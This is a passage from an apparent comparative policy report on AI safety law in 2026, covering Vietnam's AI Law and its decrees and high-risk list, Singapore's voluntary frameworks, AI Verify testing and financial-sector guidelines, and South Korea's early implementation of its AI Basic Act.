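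The rule on compensation is stronger than anything in the Korean or Japanese act. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the injured person even if everyone operated it properly. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer, but only if they have agreed to this. There are exceptions for force majeure, emergencies and damage caused entirely by the injured person's deliberate act. Because documented compliance is no defence, a company that runs self-driving buses has a reason to question its supplier closely about safety before signing a contract.

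Fines are much less clear. The AI law sets no amounts and requires the government to specify the penalties. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, the government's online newspaper, reported in *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) that Decree 401 sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about $7,600) for organisations that break the rules on the digital technology industry. The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). But the law on that industry no longer contains the AI chapter, and the breaches the newspaper describes include failing to supply data to an industry database.

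Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) reports that Decree 415 penalises breaches of science and technology rules, including those on controlled testing. The AI Law's own testing scheme partly follows the general science and technology rules, so companies in that scheme might be liable under the decree. There doesn't seem to be a decree yet that sets fines for the rest of the AI Law. Until there is one, the ministry can tell a company to suspend or recall a dangerous system but has no clear scale of fines for lesser failures, so Braithwaite would expect small breaches to go unpunished.

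### What the decree added

Articles 8 to 14, which contain most of the safety rules, each leave details to the government. Many of those details are in Decree 142. The ministry opened a consultation on the decree on 9 February 2026, and it took effect on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* (2026). The law therefore applied for its first two months without its main implementing rules.

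Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider notifies the ministry by declaring its own classification on the government's AI portal, which automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation. No official has to approve anything first. If the system uses personal data, the provider can reuse the assessment it already prepared under data protection law.

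This is quick, but it makes it easy for companies to treat the process as a formality. A company could print the code in its brochures, and customers might take it as proof of safety even though no official has looked at the system. The law also promises small companies free sample dossiers and self-assessment tools, which will save them money but may produce many identical dossiers.

The decree sets the deadlines for incident reports that the law left open. Providers and deployers have 72 hours to report urgent incidents and five working days to report other serious ones, with a further report due within 15 days. The draft had been stricter, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The final decree also lets deployers choose how to display their labels.

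VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) says the labelling duty has no grace period. That is probably right for new systems. But the law, which ranks above the decree, gives systems that were already operating on 1 March 2026 at least twelve months to meet its obligations, with no exception for labelling.

Companies had nowhere to file their notices until the ministry launched the portal on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). In June, Tilleke & Gibbins had written that the ministry had announced no formal alternative. A provider that released a medium-risk system that spring had to notify the ministry first but had no clear way to do so.

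### The 46 high-risk systems

The law's definition of high-risk AI could cover a great many systems, but the prime minister's list covers far fewer. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. The full text is in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

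| Field | Systems listed | Need outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 |

Hiring isn't on the list, so an employer's software is probably low-risk. As a result, job applicants get little from the law's recognition of them as affected persons.

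About thirty of the entries apply only if no person reviews or approves what the system does. For example, a bank's lending system is high-risk if it makes the final decision without a credit officer and the loan is above a threshold set by the central bank. South Korea's guidelines offer companies a similar exemption for human review, and there too someone has to check that the review is real. The ASEAN guide had already matched supervision to risk, but it used risk to recommend how much supervision a company should provide, whereas in Vietnam's list supervision determines whether the duties apply at all.

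Providers can assess 40 of the 46 systems themselves. These include systems that keep aircraft apart or clear them to land without a controller's approval. The other six need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessment body. Five of the six are tools for public authorities, such as systems that stop benefit payments on suspicion of fraud, and the sixth is a type of medical robot. Private industry therefore escapes compulsory outside evaluation almost entirely. (Aviation has its own certification rules, so self-assessment under the AI Law needn't mean that nobody else examines an aircraft's software.)

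### What changed between the drafts and the law

The final law is less demanding of foreign companies than the October drafts were. *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v2.0* (2025), dated 6 October, required every foreign provider of high-risk AI to appoint an authorised representative in Vietnam. Under the final law, most need only a legal contact point. A provider needs a representative or a commercial presence only if its system requires outside certification, which now applies to six kinds of system.

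The drafts, as late as the 10 October version (Quốc hội, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025), also expressly covered activities abroad that affected people in Vietnam. The final law applies to foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam". The change may make little difference to a company that sells a chatbot to Vietnamese customers, since providing the service there presumably counts. It matters more when someone uses a system entirely abroad to make decisions about people in Vietnam.

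The final law is stricter than the 10 October draft in one respect. The draft exempted research and testing done entirely within an organisation, while the final law exempts only defence, security and cryptographic work. The government then partly restored the exemption through a decree under which systems for internal use may fall outside the high and medium risk levels.

These comparisons show what changed between October and December, but not who changed it. The ministry may have softened the rules on foreign companies before the bill reached the Assembly.

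### A hospital's diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital in Hanoi has used an AI system since 2025 to mark possible tumours on lung scans. A radiologist looks at every scan and makes the diagnosis. The supplier is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is a user and the patient is an affected person.

The diagnostic system isn't listed and doesn't carry the high-risk duties. Both healthcare entries on the list are for robots that operate on or treat patients. Yet the system seems to fit the law's definition of high risk, because a missed tumour can kill someone. Article 6 also singles out healthcare as a field that needs stricter management.

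It is probably not medium-risk either, because the radiologist knows that the marks come from AI. That leaves the lowest level, where the supplier needs no dossier, notice or conformity assessment, and the hospital has no duty under Article 14 to keep a radiologist involved. If the system misses a tumour and the patient sues, the special rule on compensation doesn't apply, so the patient must rely on ordinary civil law.

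Both companies still have general duties to keep the system safe, and must report a serious incident. Because the hospital was using the system before 1 March 2026, they have until 1 September 2027 to comply. Officials can suspend the system before then if they find a risk of serious damage. Rules on medical devices may require more, and the health ministry could add requirements for AI under Article 6.

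A surgical robot would have to meet the high-risk duties. A hospital that started using one in July 2026 would have until 1 September 2027 to comply, while a hospital that started in October 2026 would have only until 1 March 2027. The law normally requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system enters service, but the prime minister's decision in effect lets systems that start within six months of 15 August 2026 complete the assessment afterwards.

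### Hardening or borrowing

Rajah & Tann Asia writes that Vietnam's law takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, and the wording supports this. Both laws define an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and their definitions of provider and deployer are similar. Both require machine-readable marks on AI output, and both relax the labelling rules for deepfakes in artistic works so that labels don't spoil people's enjoyment.

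Labels, incident reports and outside evaluation are all in the EU act, but Decision 1290 recommended none of them. Borrowing explains these provisions much better than hardening does. It also explains the speed, because Vietnam could adapt a finished foreign statute instead of working out from its own experience which voluntary rules were ready to become law.

Human control is the strongest example of a voluntary principle hardening into law. The EU act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, while Article 4 of Vietnam's law sets a general principle of keeping human control over "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems", which is closer in scope to the controllability principle of 2024. But the precise duties are in Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems and resembles the EU act.

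The compensation rule, the law's strongest protection for injured people, seems to have come from older binding Vietnamese law. The EU act has nothing like it, but Vietnam's Civil Code of 2015 already made owners of especially dangerous things, such as motor vehicles and power lines, pay for damage even when they were not at fault, with nearly identical exceptions.

Vietnam also left out parts of the EU act, including its classification of AI for hiring as high-risk and its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

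### Grading the eight provisions

| Provision | Decision 1290 (2024) | Rules in force by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Assess risks in advance and reduce them | All providers classify their systems; risk management for listed systems | Kept as a duty, mostly for listed systems |
| Testing before release | Test in a closed setting first | Conformity assessment for listed systems, usually by the provider | Kept as a duty for listed systems |
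| Human oversight | Pay attention to control and shutdown | Design and operating duties for listed systems; a principle for all others | Kept as a duty for listed systems |
| Labelling and disclosure | General transparency | Notices, machine-readable marks and visible labels | Kept as a duty; labels newly added |
| Incident reporting | No report to an authority | Reports within 72 hours or five working days, at every risk level | Newly added |
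| Outside evaluation | None | Certification of six kinds of system | Newly added, mainly for public authorities' systems |
| Record-keeping | No specific duty | Documents and logs for listed systems | Newly added |
| Redress | Accountability in general terms | Compensation without fault for listed systems | Newly added |

On paper, Vietnam made more of the eight provisions binding than South Korea or Japan did. The pre-emption theory implies that companies accept duties that cost little and resist incident reporting, outside evaluation and redress, yet Vietnam enacted all three. Outside evaluation fits the theory better given the list, under which private companies rarely need a certificate.

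A provider could meet the duties to classify a system and notify the ministry with paperwork alone. In a self-assessment, an honest provider would find faults and fix them, but a careless one could fill in the same forms, and only an inspection would reveal the difference. The duty to pay compensation is harder to meet with paperwork alone. So is the duty to design for human intervention, provided that an inspector tries to stop the system instead of only reading its documentation.

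### The government's case and the doubts about it

Nguyen Manh Hung, then the science minister, said that AI should be a support tool and that people must remain responsible for critical social matters, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. Officials also say that self-assessment followed by inspection protects people without holding up new products, as in Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*. This is a reasonable choice for a country with many small technology companies, because a short-staffed ministry could delay harmless products for months if every provider had to wait for official approval.

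But later inspection also needs staff. The ministry must inspect high-risk systems periodically, supervise medium-risk ones and respond to incidents at every level, while also promoting the industry. It has been slow to build the system. The portal opened almost six months after the law took effect. In May, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out conformity assessments.

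The law gives officials wide discretion. The prime minister can add systems to the list or remove them without a vote in the Assembly. Authorities can ask for a system to be suspended or recalled "when necessary" after a serious incident. The ban on fake content covers material "capable of" seriously endangering national security or social order, so officials could use it against satire or criticism of the government as well as against fraud.

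The law places some limits on the state's own use of AI. Public agencies that operate high-risk systems must publish impact assessments, except for secrets and personal data. They are also responsible for complying with a new national ethics framework, which makes it closer to a duty than to soft law for them. The law only encourages companies to apply the framework.

However, the law doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for defence or security, where the risk to individuals may be greatest. The high-risk list includes systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to those people. A public authority can use such a system if it has a certificate. The EU prohibits inferring race or religious belief from individuals' biometric data, with narrow exceptions.

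## Singapore: voluntary frameworks and a few narrow statutes

Singapore has no general AI statute. In August 2026 it had no immediate plans for one, according to Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, an article by a law and computing scholar at Singapore Management University. In November a minister told Parliament that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards. Its general AI rules are still voluntary, but Parliament has legislated against a few specific harms, and the financial regulator has issued AI guidelines that banks will find hard to ignore.

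### Three frameworks

The Personal Data Protection Commission published the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. It advises companies on internal governance, human involvement in decisions, the quality of data and models, and communication with customers. It bases the level of human supervision on the likelihood and severity of harm, as does the 2024 ASEAN guide.

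A second framework, for generative AI, followed in May 2024. It covered several subjects that the first had barely touched, including incident reporting, testing by third parties and marks that show where AI content came from. It also suggested that developers disclose safety information in a standard form, like a food label, and raised insurance as a way to compensate people.

The third framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The government updated it in May. The framework recommends that companies limit what an agent can reach and do, make named people accountable for the agent, and require human approval before significant actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system that has usually been right.

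Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, but together they touch on all eight safety provisions. Neither South Korea's 2020 standards nor Vietnam's nine principles touched on all eight.

### What an AI Verify test does

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit. The government released it in 2022, and a foundation now looks after it. Companies use it to check an AI system against 11 principles. The original toolkit works on models that classify or score, such as a model used in loan decisions. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications that use language models.

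A test of a lending model has four steps:

1. The company runs the toolkit on its own computers and loads the model along with test data that it has chosen.
2. The software tests the model for fairness, robustness and explainability.
3. Staff work through a checklist on matters that software can't measure, such as accountability and human oversight, and note the documents that support their answers.
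4. The toolkit combines the test results and the answers in a report.

Suppose the test data include 600 men and 400 women, all past borrowers who repaid their loans, and the model would have rejected 60 of the men and 80 of the women. The report shows that the model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of creditworthy men and 20 per cent of creditworthy women. It also shows how much accuracy falls when the software alters the inputs slightly, and which inputs, such as income or postcode, affected the decisions most.

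AI Verify has no pass mark. If a bank tests its lending model and finds that it wrongly rejects women at twice the rate of men, the bank decides whether that is acceptable and can keep the report to itself. The bank also chooses the test data, and a different set of borrowers might have shown a smaller gap or none.

On the checklist, a company can record that it has a procedure for overriding the model even if nobody has tried to use it, so on human oversight the report may be little better than the paperwork South Korea requires. The technical tests, including those for fairness, are harder to satisfy with documents alone because they run the model itself. In this respect, Singapore's voluntary test examines an AI system more directly than most of the binding duties in South Korea's act do.

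### Statutes against particular harms

Lim recounts that Parliament took about five weeks in late 2024 to pass an amendment banning manipulated depictions of election candidates. The amendment prohibits online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. It applies during the election period, whether someone made the content with AI or ordinary editing software, and even if the content flatters the candidate. Officials can order people and platforms to take the content down.

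Parliament banned a small class of content outright because existing laws on falsehoods did not directly cover it. The ban did not come from a framework. A few months earlier, the generative AI framework had recommended marking AI content so that people could tell its origin, but Parliament left that recommendation voluntary.

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, also targets specific harms. It provides for a commission to help victims of online abuse, including harassment, the publication of private information, and faked material about a person. The commission can direct whoever posted the material, or the platform, to remove it. Victims of some of these harms can also sue on new grounds.

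For someone whose photograph a stranger has turned into a sexual image, this remedy is more useful than the label South Korea's AI act would require, but it comes after the image exists. The Singapore act strengthens the provision on redress, but it doesn't make the developer test the image generator or stop it from producing such pictures.

Lim observes that the system responds fastest to the harms citizens can see most easily, such as scams and deepfakes. South Korea's law on loot-box odds similarly followed protests by players. A flaw in a bank's lending model may affect more people than one fake video, but few of them will know about it, so they are unlikely to press for a law.

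### Laws that already applied

Singapore's data protection law came before any of its voluntary AI frameworks. The Personal Data Protection Act dates from 2012, and the commission that enforces it later wrote the first framework. In 2024 the commission also published voluntary guidelines on how the act, which is binding, applies to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions.

The commission has published enforcement decisions since 2016. Lim cites penalties totalling S$1 million after hackers stole patient records from SingHealth, a health group. The case concerned data security rather than AI, but the same duty would apply to an AI company that left personal data exposed.

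Singapore also gives orders to large foreign companies. Under another statute, the Online Criminal Harms Act, the authorities issued their first implementation directive to Meta in September 2025, over impersonation scams. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. South Korea's games committee has had more trouble with foreign companies, though most were far smaller and had less business to lose.

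Sector law contains stricter duties. Companies normally need a licence and product registration to supply AI medical software. The Health Sciences Authority is running a sandbox, a trial scheme with relaxed rules, in which selected public healthcare institutions can use software they developed without going through this process. In return they accept safeguards such as statements about their quality systems, notice before deployment and clinician oversight. The Hanoi hospital in the earlier example had no duty under Vietnam's AI law to keep a clinician involved.

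Rules from 2017 on driverless vehicle trials require official permission, insurance and a device that records data. They concern road safety and aren't based on the AI frameworks, which came later. The Workplace Fairness Act isn't based on the frameworks either. Once it is in force, a larger employer might be liable under it for discriminatory hiring software.

### The financial guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to the law firm Linklaters. In 2024 it reviewed how major banks were using AI. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that MAS drew on this review and on discussions with financial institutions to draft a fuller set of guidelines.

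The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on its AI risk management guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. In March 2026 a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped MAS produce a handbook on applying the guidelines, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026.

Singapore's AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions apply to all such institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear responsibility for AI risks, risk management throughout a system's life, control of risks from other companies' AI, and measures in proportion to the risk. Boards and senior managers have to oversee this work, including by deciding how much risk the institution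 will accept.

A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company develops or operates, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). South Korea's guidelines took nearly the opposite approach to companies that buy AI. The MAS approach is better for customers, because the bank knows how it uses the software and can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer questions.

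The guidelines take effect in two phases. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, gives the dates:

| Part of the guidelines | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems | From 7 October 2027 |
| Sections 5 and 6 | Controls over a system's life, and the firm's capabilities | By 7 October 2028 |

The draft had proposed 12 months for everything. Its controls included human oversight, testing and monitoring, Fintech News Singapore reported. MAS has given institutions an extra year for the controls, the part most likely to change an AI system. A bank can do much of the first phase by adopting policies and assigning responsibilities. The order is sensible because a bank has to know which AI systems it uses before it can decide how to test them, but until October 2028 a bank's documents could look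 good while its controls are weak.

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial markets, had supported the draft's aims but warned of unnecessary burdens and duplication. MAS may have extended the timetable in response, or because it had found in its own review that institutions were at different stages.

### Why a bank would follow a guideline

Under MAS's general policy, an institution that ignores a guideline commits no offence and faces no fine. But MAS also licenses and inspects institutions, and how well they follow guidelines can affect its assessment of their risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells described the draft and the handbook as "non-binding" but also "supervisory-ready".

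Japanese administrative guidance got its force in the same way, but Japan and South Korea now forbid officials to disadvantage a company for refusing guidance. Singapore has no general administrative procedure act with such a rule, and MAS openly states that it may take observance of its guidelines into account. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the guidelines are low on obligation but high on delegation, because a powerful agency interprets them and checks how institutions apply them.

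MAS can escalate from questioning managers to ordering an inspection, restricting an activity and ultimately revoking a licence. Lim points to the S$27.45 million in penalties MAS imposed on nine institutions in July 2025. The penalties were for failures in anti-money-laundering controls, where MAS has binding rules, so they don't show how it would treat a bank that tested its AI badly. But they do give such a bank a reason to stay on good terms with MAS.

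The guidelines fit the way-station account of soft law better than any of the three AI statutes do. MAS began with broad principles, looked at what banks were doing, and wrote more detailed expectations eight years later. But if supervision works, MAS may never need to make the guidelines binding.

AI agents are already complicating human oversight. In July 2026 MAS and industry participants published a white paper on agents in finance. MAS acknowledged that agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The proposed system checks and records each action before the agent carries it out. If an agent tries to make a payment above its limit, for example, software can stop the payment. People still set the limits, but they no longer review every decision. MAS plans to consult in 2027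 on what further guidance institutions need for agents.

### Which provisions have binding force

| Provision | Binding rule in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Only for particular activities, such as some uses of personal data without consent |
| Testing before release | Only in regulated fields, such as medical software |
| Human oversight | Only under particular schemes, such as the medical sandbox |
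| Labelling and disclosure | No general duty to label AI content; some fakes of candidates banned during elections |
| Incident reporting | Serious data breaches and some cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI caused them |
| Outside evaluation | Only in regulated fields, such as medical devices |
| Record-keeping | Only in particular fields, such as driverless vehicle trials |
| Redress | Claims over some online harms and breaches of data protection law |

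Singapore has no binding rule that applies any of the eight to AI in general. Neither does Japan, even though it has an AI statute. The two countries could diverge if Japan passes its bill on advanced AI.

A Singapore bank that uses AI to recommend loans will face expectations on testing and oversight even if a loan officer makes the final decision. In South Korea and Vietnam, the officer's involvement would probably take the system out of the strictest category. So in a regulated industry like banking, a Singapore company may do more to control its AI without a statute than South Korea's statute requires. This depends on how MAS supervises the guidelines, which nobody can observe before October 2027.

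### The case for testing without compulsion

Lim argues that evidence of safety can partly replace a general statute. Regulators learn which tests are practical before they require any, and companies can design products to meet a test instead of guessing what a vague law means. Singapore is also too small for its own law to change how the largest developers build their models, but it may have more influence by writing tests that other countries accept. In April 2026 its agencies proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

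Market pressure could make testing nearly compulsory. If every hospital asked for a test report before buying software, a supplier without one would lose sales, and even a supplier with mediocre results might publish them because withholding them would look worse. Lim expects procurement, insurance and customers' own checks to make some voluntary frameworks nearly compulsory in this way. The state can speed this up by using its testing tools on its own AI systems.

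No company has to take part, and one that suspects its model is unfair has the least reason to test it. Customers who never ask for a report don't give it a reason either. British games companies often failed to follow their own industry's rule on disclosing loot-box odds, even though disclosing odds is much cheaper than testing a model.

Market pressure also depends on who is buying. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has to deal with its mistakes, so it wants the software to work. An employer who buys hiring software may care more about speed and price than about the good applicants the software rejects, most of whom the employer will never hear of. Those applicants can't choose different software, so a voluntary test helps them only if the employer, an insurer or an official demands one.

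Adoption figures would help to settle this, but the few that exist mostly count participants. A pilot in 2025 paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testers, and the financial handbook involved 24 firms. Some companies are clearly willing to help develop tests, but those that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Lim gives no figure for how many companies have used AI Verify. Even with that figure, we would still need to know how many changed or withdrew a system because of the results.

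Lim also accepts that the approach has a gap, because it works through the company that deploys AI in Singapore, such as a bank or clinic. If somebody abroad uses a model to attack a Singapore company, there may be no local deployer to do any testing. A serious fault in an underlying model could also affect many industries without being any one regulator's responsibility. South Korea's rules on high-performance AI and Japan's proposed bill are meant to address these risks.

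### What ministers said in late 2026

On 17 September, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She added, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI."

AsiaOne presented this as a proposal for regulation, while CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) referred to safeguards. CNA's description is safer because Teo said that AI safeguards needed more research and testing, and her examples of Singapore's work were AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the voluntary frameworks. Her comparison with aviation does point towards binding rules, since airlines must follow aviation safety law, but she promised no statute and set no date.

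Teo was sharper on 2 October, when she argued that AI companies' existing safeguards were insufficient as models became more capable (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026). Companies filter content, verify users and test models before release, but a malicious user can switch to an openly available model. This is a problem for any policy that relies on developers to test their own products, whether the tests are voluntary or compulsory. Teo proposed a combination of measures, including stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI (Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, 2026).

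Four days later, the government came closest to promising new rules when it said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). "Safeguards" could mean a statute, licence conditions or a fourth framework. On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, described the work as reviewing and strengthening the government's frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

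Singapore and several other countries have also asked the companies that build the most advanced models for more transparency and cooperation on future threats, K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Some companies did not cooperate when Japan asked similar questions backed by a statute. Singapore has no general AI statute and a much smaller market than Japan.

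On 4 November Parliament debated who should be responsible for what AI agents do. Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry in which anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and what it had authority to do. If an agent ordered goods for a company, the seller could confirm that the company had authorised the purchase and would know whom to pursue if the payment failed.

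Jasmin Lau, replying for the government, supported the aims but did not commit to the registry. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and consider whether a national registry might eventually be needed. She left open whether companies would have to register their agents and who would pay for the damage if an agent acted outside its authority.

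Lau also described several trials. A government agency is working with Google, Cloudflare and other companies to test whether the internet's domain name system, which connects web addresses to computers, could help identify agents. The government's technology agency is building a registry of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. Named civil servants may therefore be held accountable for their agents before any private company is.

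## What regulators and companies did once the laws applied

South Korea's AI act has the fullest public record of the three AI statutes. That record consists mostly of proposals to change the act and questions from companies, with very little about AI systems that companies redesigned or withdrew because of the act.

### What Korean companies asked

The science ministry, MSIT, opened a help desk on 22 January 2026, the day the act took effect. By 3 February it had received 172 enquiries, according to Asia Business Daily. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* gives a total of 552 after about ten weeks, 290 online and the rest by phone. Weekly enquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth, which the ministry took as a sign that companies understood the act better.

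Online enquiries kept falling. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the total had reached only 461 by late September, which works out at about 29 a week in the first ten weeks and about seven a week over the next six months.

Better understanding is one explanation. But a company that can't yet be fined may also have put the problem off, or paid a law firm to answer it. Some startups had a reason to stay away from the help desk altogether, because they were reluctant to give the government internal documents and details of their technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*

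Of the 461 online enquiries, 212 were about the duty to tell people about AI and label its output. More than a quarter (117) were about whether a system was high-impact, which determines whether some of the act's main duties apply. These are running totals, so they don't show whether companies had moved on to other questions by September.

The government also held briefings for small companies, which more than 300 people attended and about 9,000 watched on YouTube, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Continue AI Policy Briefings*. The turnout shows interest but doesn't measure how ready companies were. The survey in which 98 per cent of startups said they were unprepared dates from December 2025, before the act applied, so it can't show how many have prepared since.

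### Labels on generated content

The labelling duty applies to more products than any other. Companies have complained in particular about having to tell users that AI made the content even when they choose an invisible label, such as metadata. Critics told 조 that this requirement makes invisible labels hardly worth using.

If they are right, the rule encourages a company that wants to do as little as possible to put a logo in the corner of the picture, where anyone can crop it out. An invisible watermark can be harder to remove, but the company that runs a service often can't add one because it uses somebody else's model. A lawyer quoted in the same article would therefore put the duty on the model's developer.

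These complaints show what companies find awkward. They don't show how many companies label their output, or whether users notice.

### A year without fines

There is no public record of MSIT investigating a company, issuing a corrective order or imposing a fine under the act. This is expected during the grace period, when the ministry investigates only serious cases. Perhaps no serious case occurred, or one did and the ministry didn't hear of it, because suppliers of high-impact AI don't have to report incidents to it.

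Inspectors would also have lacked some of the rules they needed. MSIT published a draft notice on the duties of suppliers of high-impact AI in March and another on the safety of high-performance AI in July. Neither was final on 29 October, when the big-business group the Federation of Korean Industries said it had asked MSIT to finish them. The delay to the July notice matters more because it will be binding, while the details for high-impact AI are only recommendations.

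In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, South Korea had a statute on such systems but, awkwardly, not the notice that would put it into practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted outside evaluation each time AI reached a certain level of capability, according to *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026).

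The ministry is also rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, so companies may learn what counts as high-impact AI around when the ministry could start enforcing the rules, or some months later.

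A year without fines still shows whether companies can work out what the act requires, and the enquiries suggest that many couldn't do so alone. It also shows which duties companies dislike enough to lobby against, and gives the ministry time to fix bad rules before anyone is fined for breaking them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the approach as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. AWS sells AI services, so it has an interest in lenient rules.

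But such a year can't show whether the act deters anyone. A company that complied may have been preparing for fines in 2027, or may have wanted to satisfy a customer in Europe. A company's failure to comply is weak evidence of how it will behave once fines are possible.

An empty enforcement record isn't evidence of safety either. In January the government thought no Korean system yet fell under the strictest duties. If that was still true in December, no Korean system could have breached them.

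### The lender that provides loans, not AI

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a more basic problem at a seminar on 16 November, which 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Suppose a lender builds its own AI model and uses it to score people who apply for loans. It could argue as follows:

1. The act's duties fall on companies that develop and provide AI, and on companies that use another firm's AI to provide a product or service.
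2. The lender developed its model but doesn't provide it to anyone.
3. It doesn't use another firm's AI.
4. Its customers receive loans. The lender is therefore not an AI business under the act, and doesn't have to tell applicants that AI scored them.

Kang did not endorse this reading and wants the act amended to rule it out. An applicant who doesn't know AI was involved has no reason to question the score or ask for a remedy.

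Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, gives the lender some support in an August column, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Lee writes that using AI for internal work does not by itself make a company an AI business, and that the duty to give notice has an exception for purely internal use. But Lee's example is an employee who summarises documents, which affects nobody outside the company. A loan score decides whether an applicant gets money, and Lee lists loan screening among the uses that need closer examination. A court could reasonably hold that the lender provides a service that uses AI, even though only the lender uses the software.

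Buying the software wouldn't help the applicant much. Under the ministry's guidelines, a lender that buys a scoring system is probably only a user, like the employer that buys hiring software, and the supplier has to manage the system's risks. If the lender builds the system and its argument succeeds, nobody has to manage those risks, so a large bank could escape the act by building its own AI. In Singapore, by contrast, the financial regulator's guidelines would apply to a bank whether it built the model or bought it.

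A lender that accepts that it is an AI business still has to decide whether its system is high-impact. Kang said that if a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the score, someone still has to establish how much the score affected the result. The lender's records could help. If officers depart from the model's recommendation in only three of 1,000 applications, it would be hard to call their review substantive, though the model might simply be very good. If they depart from it in 150, they are clearly affecting the results. Kang found similar uncertainty over AI that sets insurance premiums, trades shares automatically or manages employees after they are hired.

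Kang also said that companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services outside the high-impact category that could still harm consumers. This is weak evidence for the prediction, drawn from Abbott and Snidal, that voluntary safety work continues outside a statute's scope, because the companies were still only considering the idea and those that consult a lawyer about AI risk are probably more careful than most.

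### A review after nine weeks

MSIT began reviewing the act almost at once. In late March, it formed a study group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* (Lee, 2026) called this an early review. In September, a drafting group began turning the discussions into clauses. It considered writing alternative versions of a clause where members disagreed sharply. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

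The group was reopening arguments that the National Assembly had put off when it passed the bill. There had been no enforcement for it to learn from.

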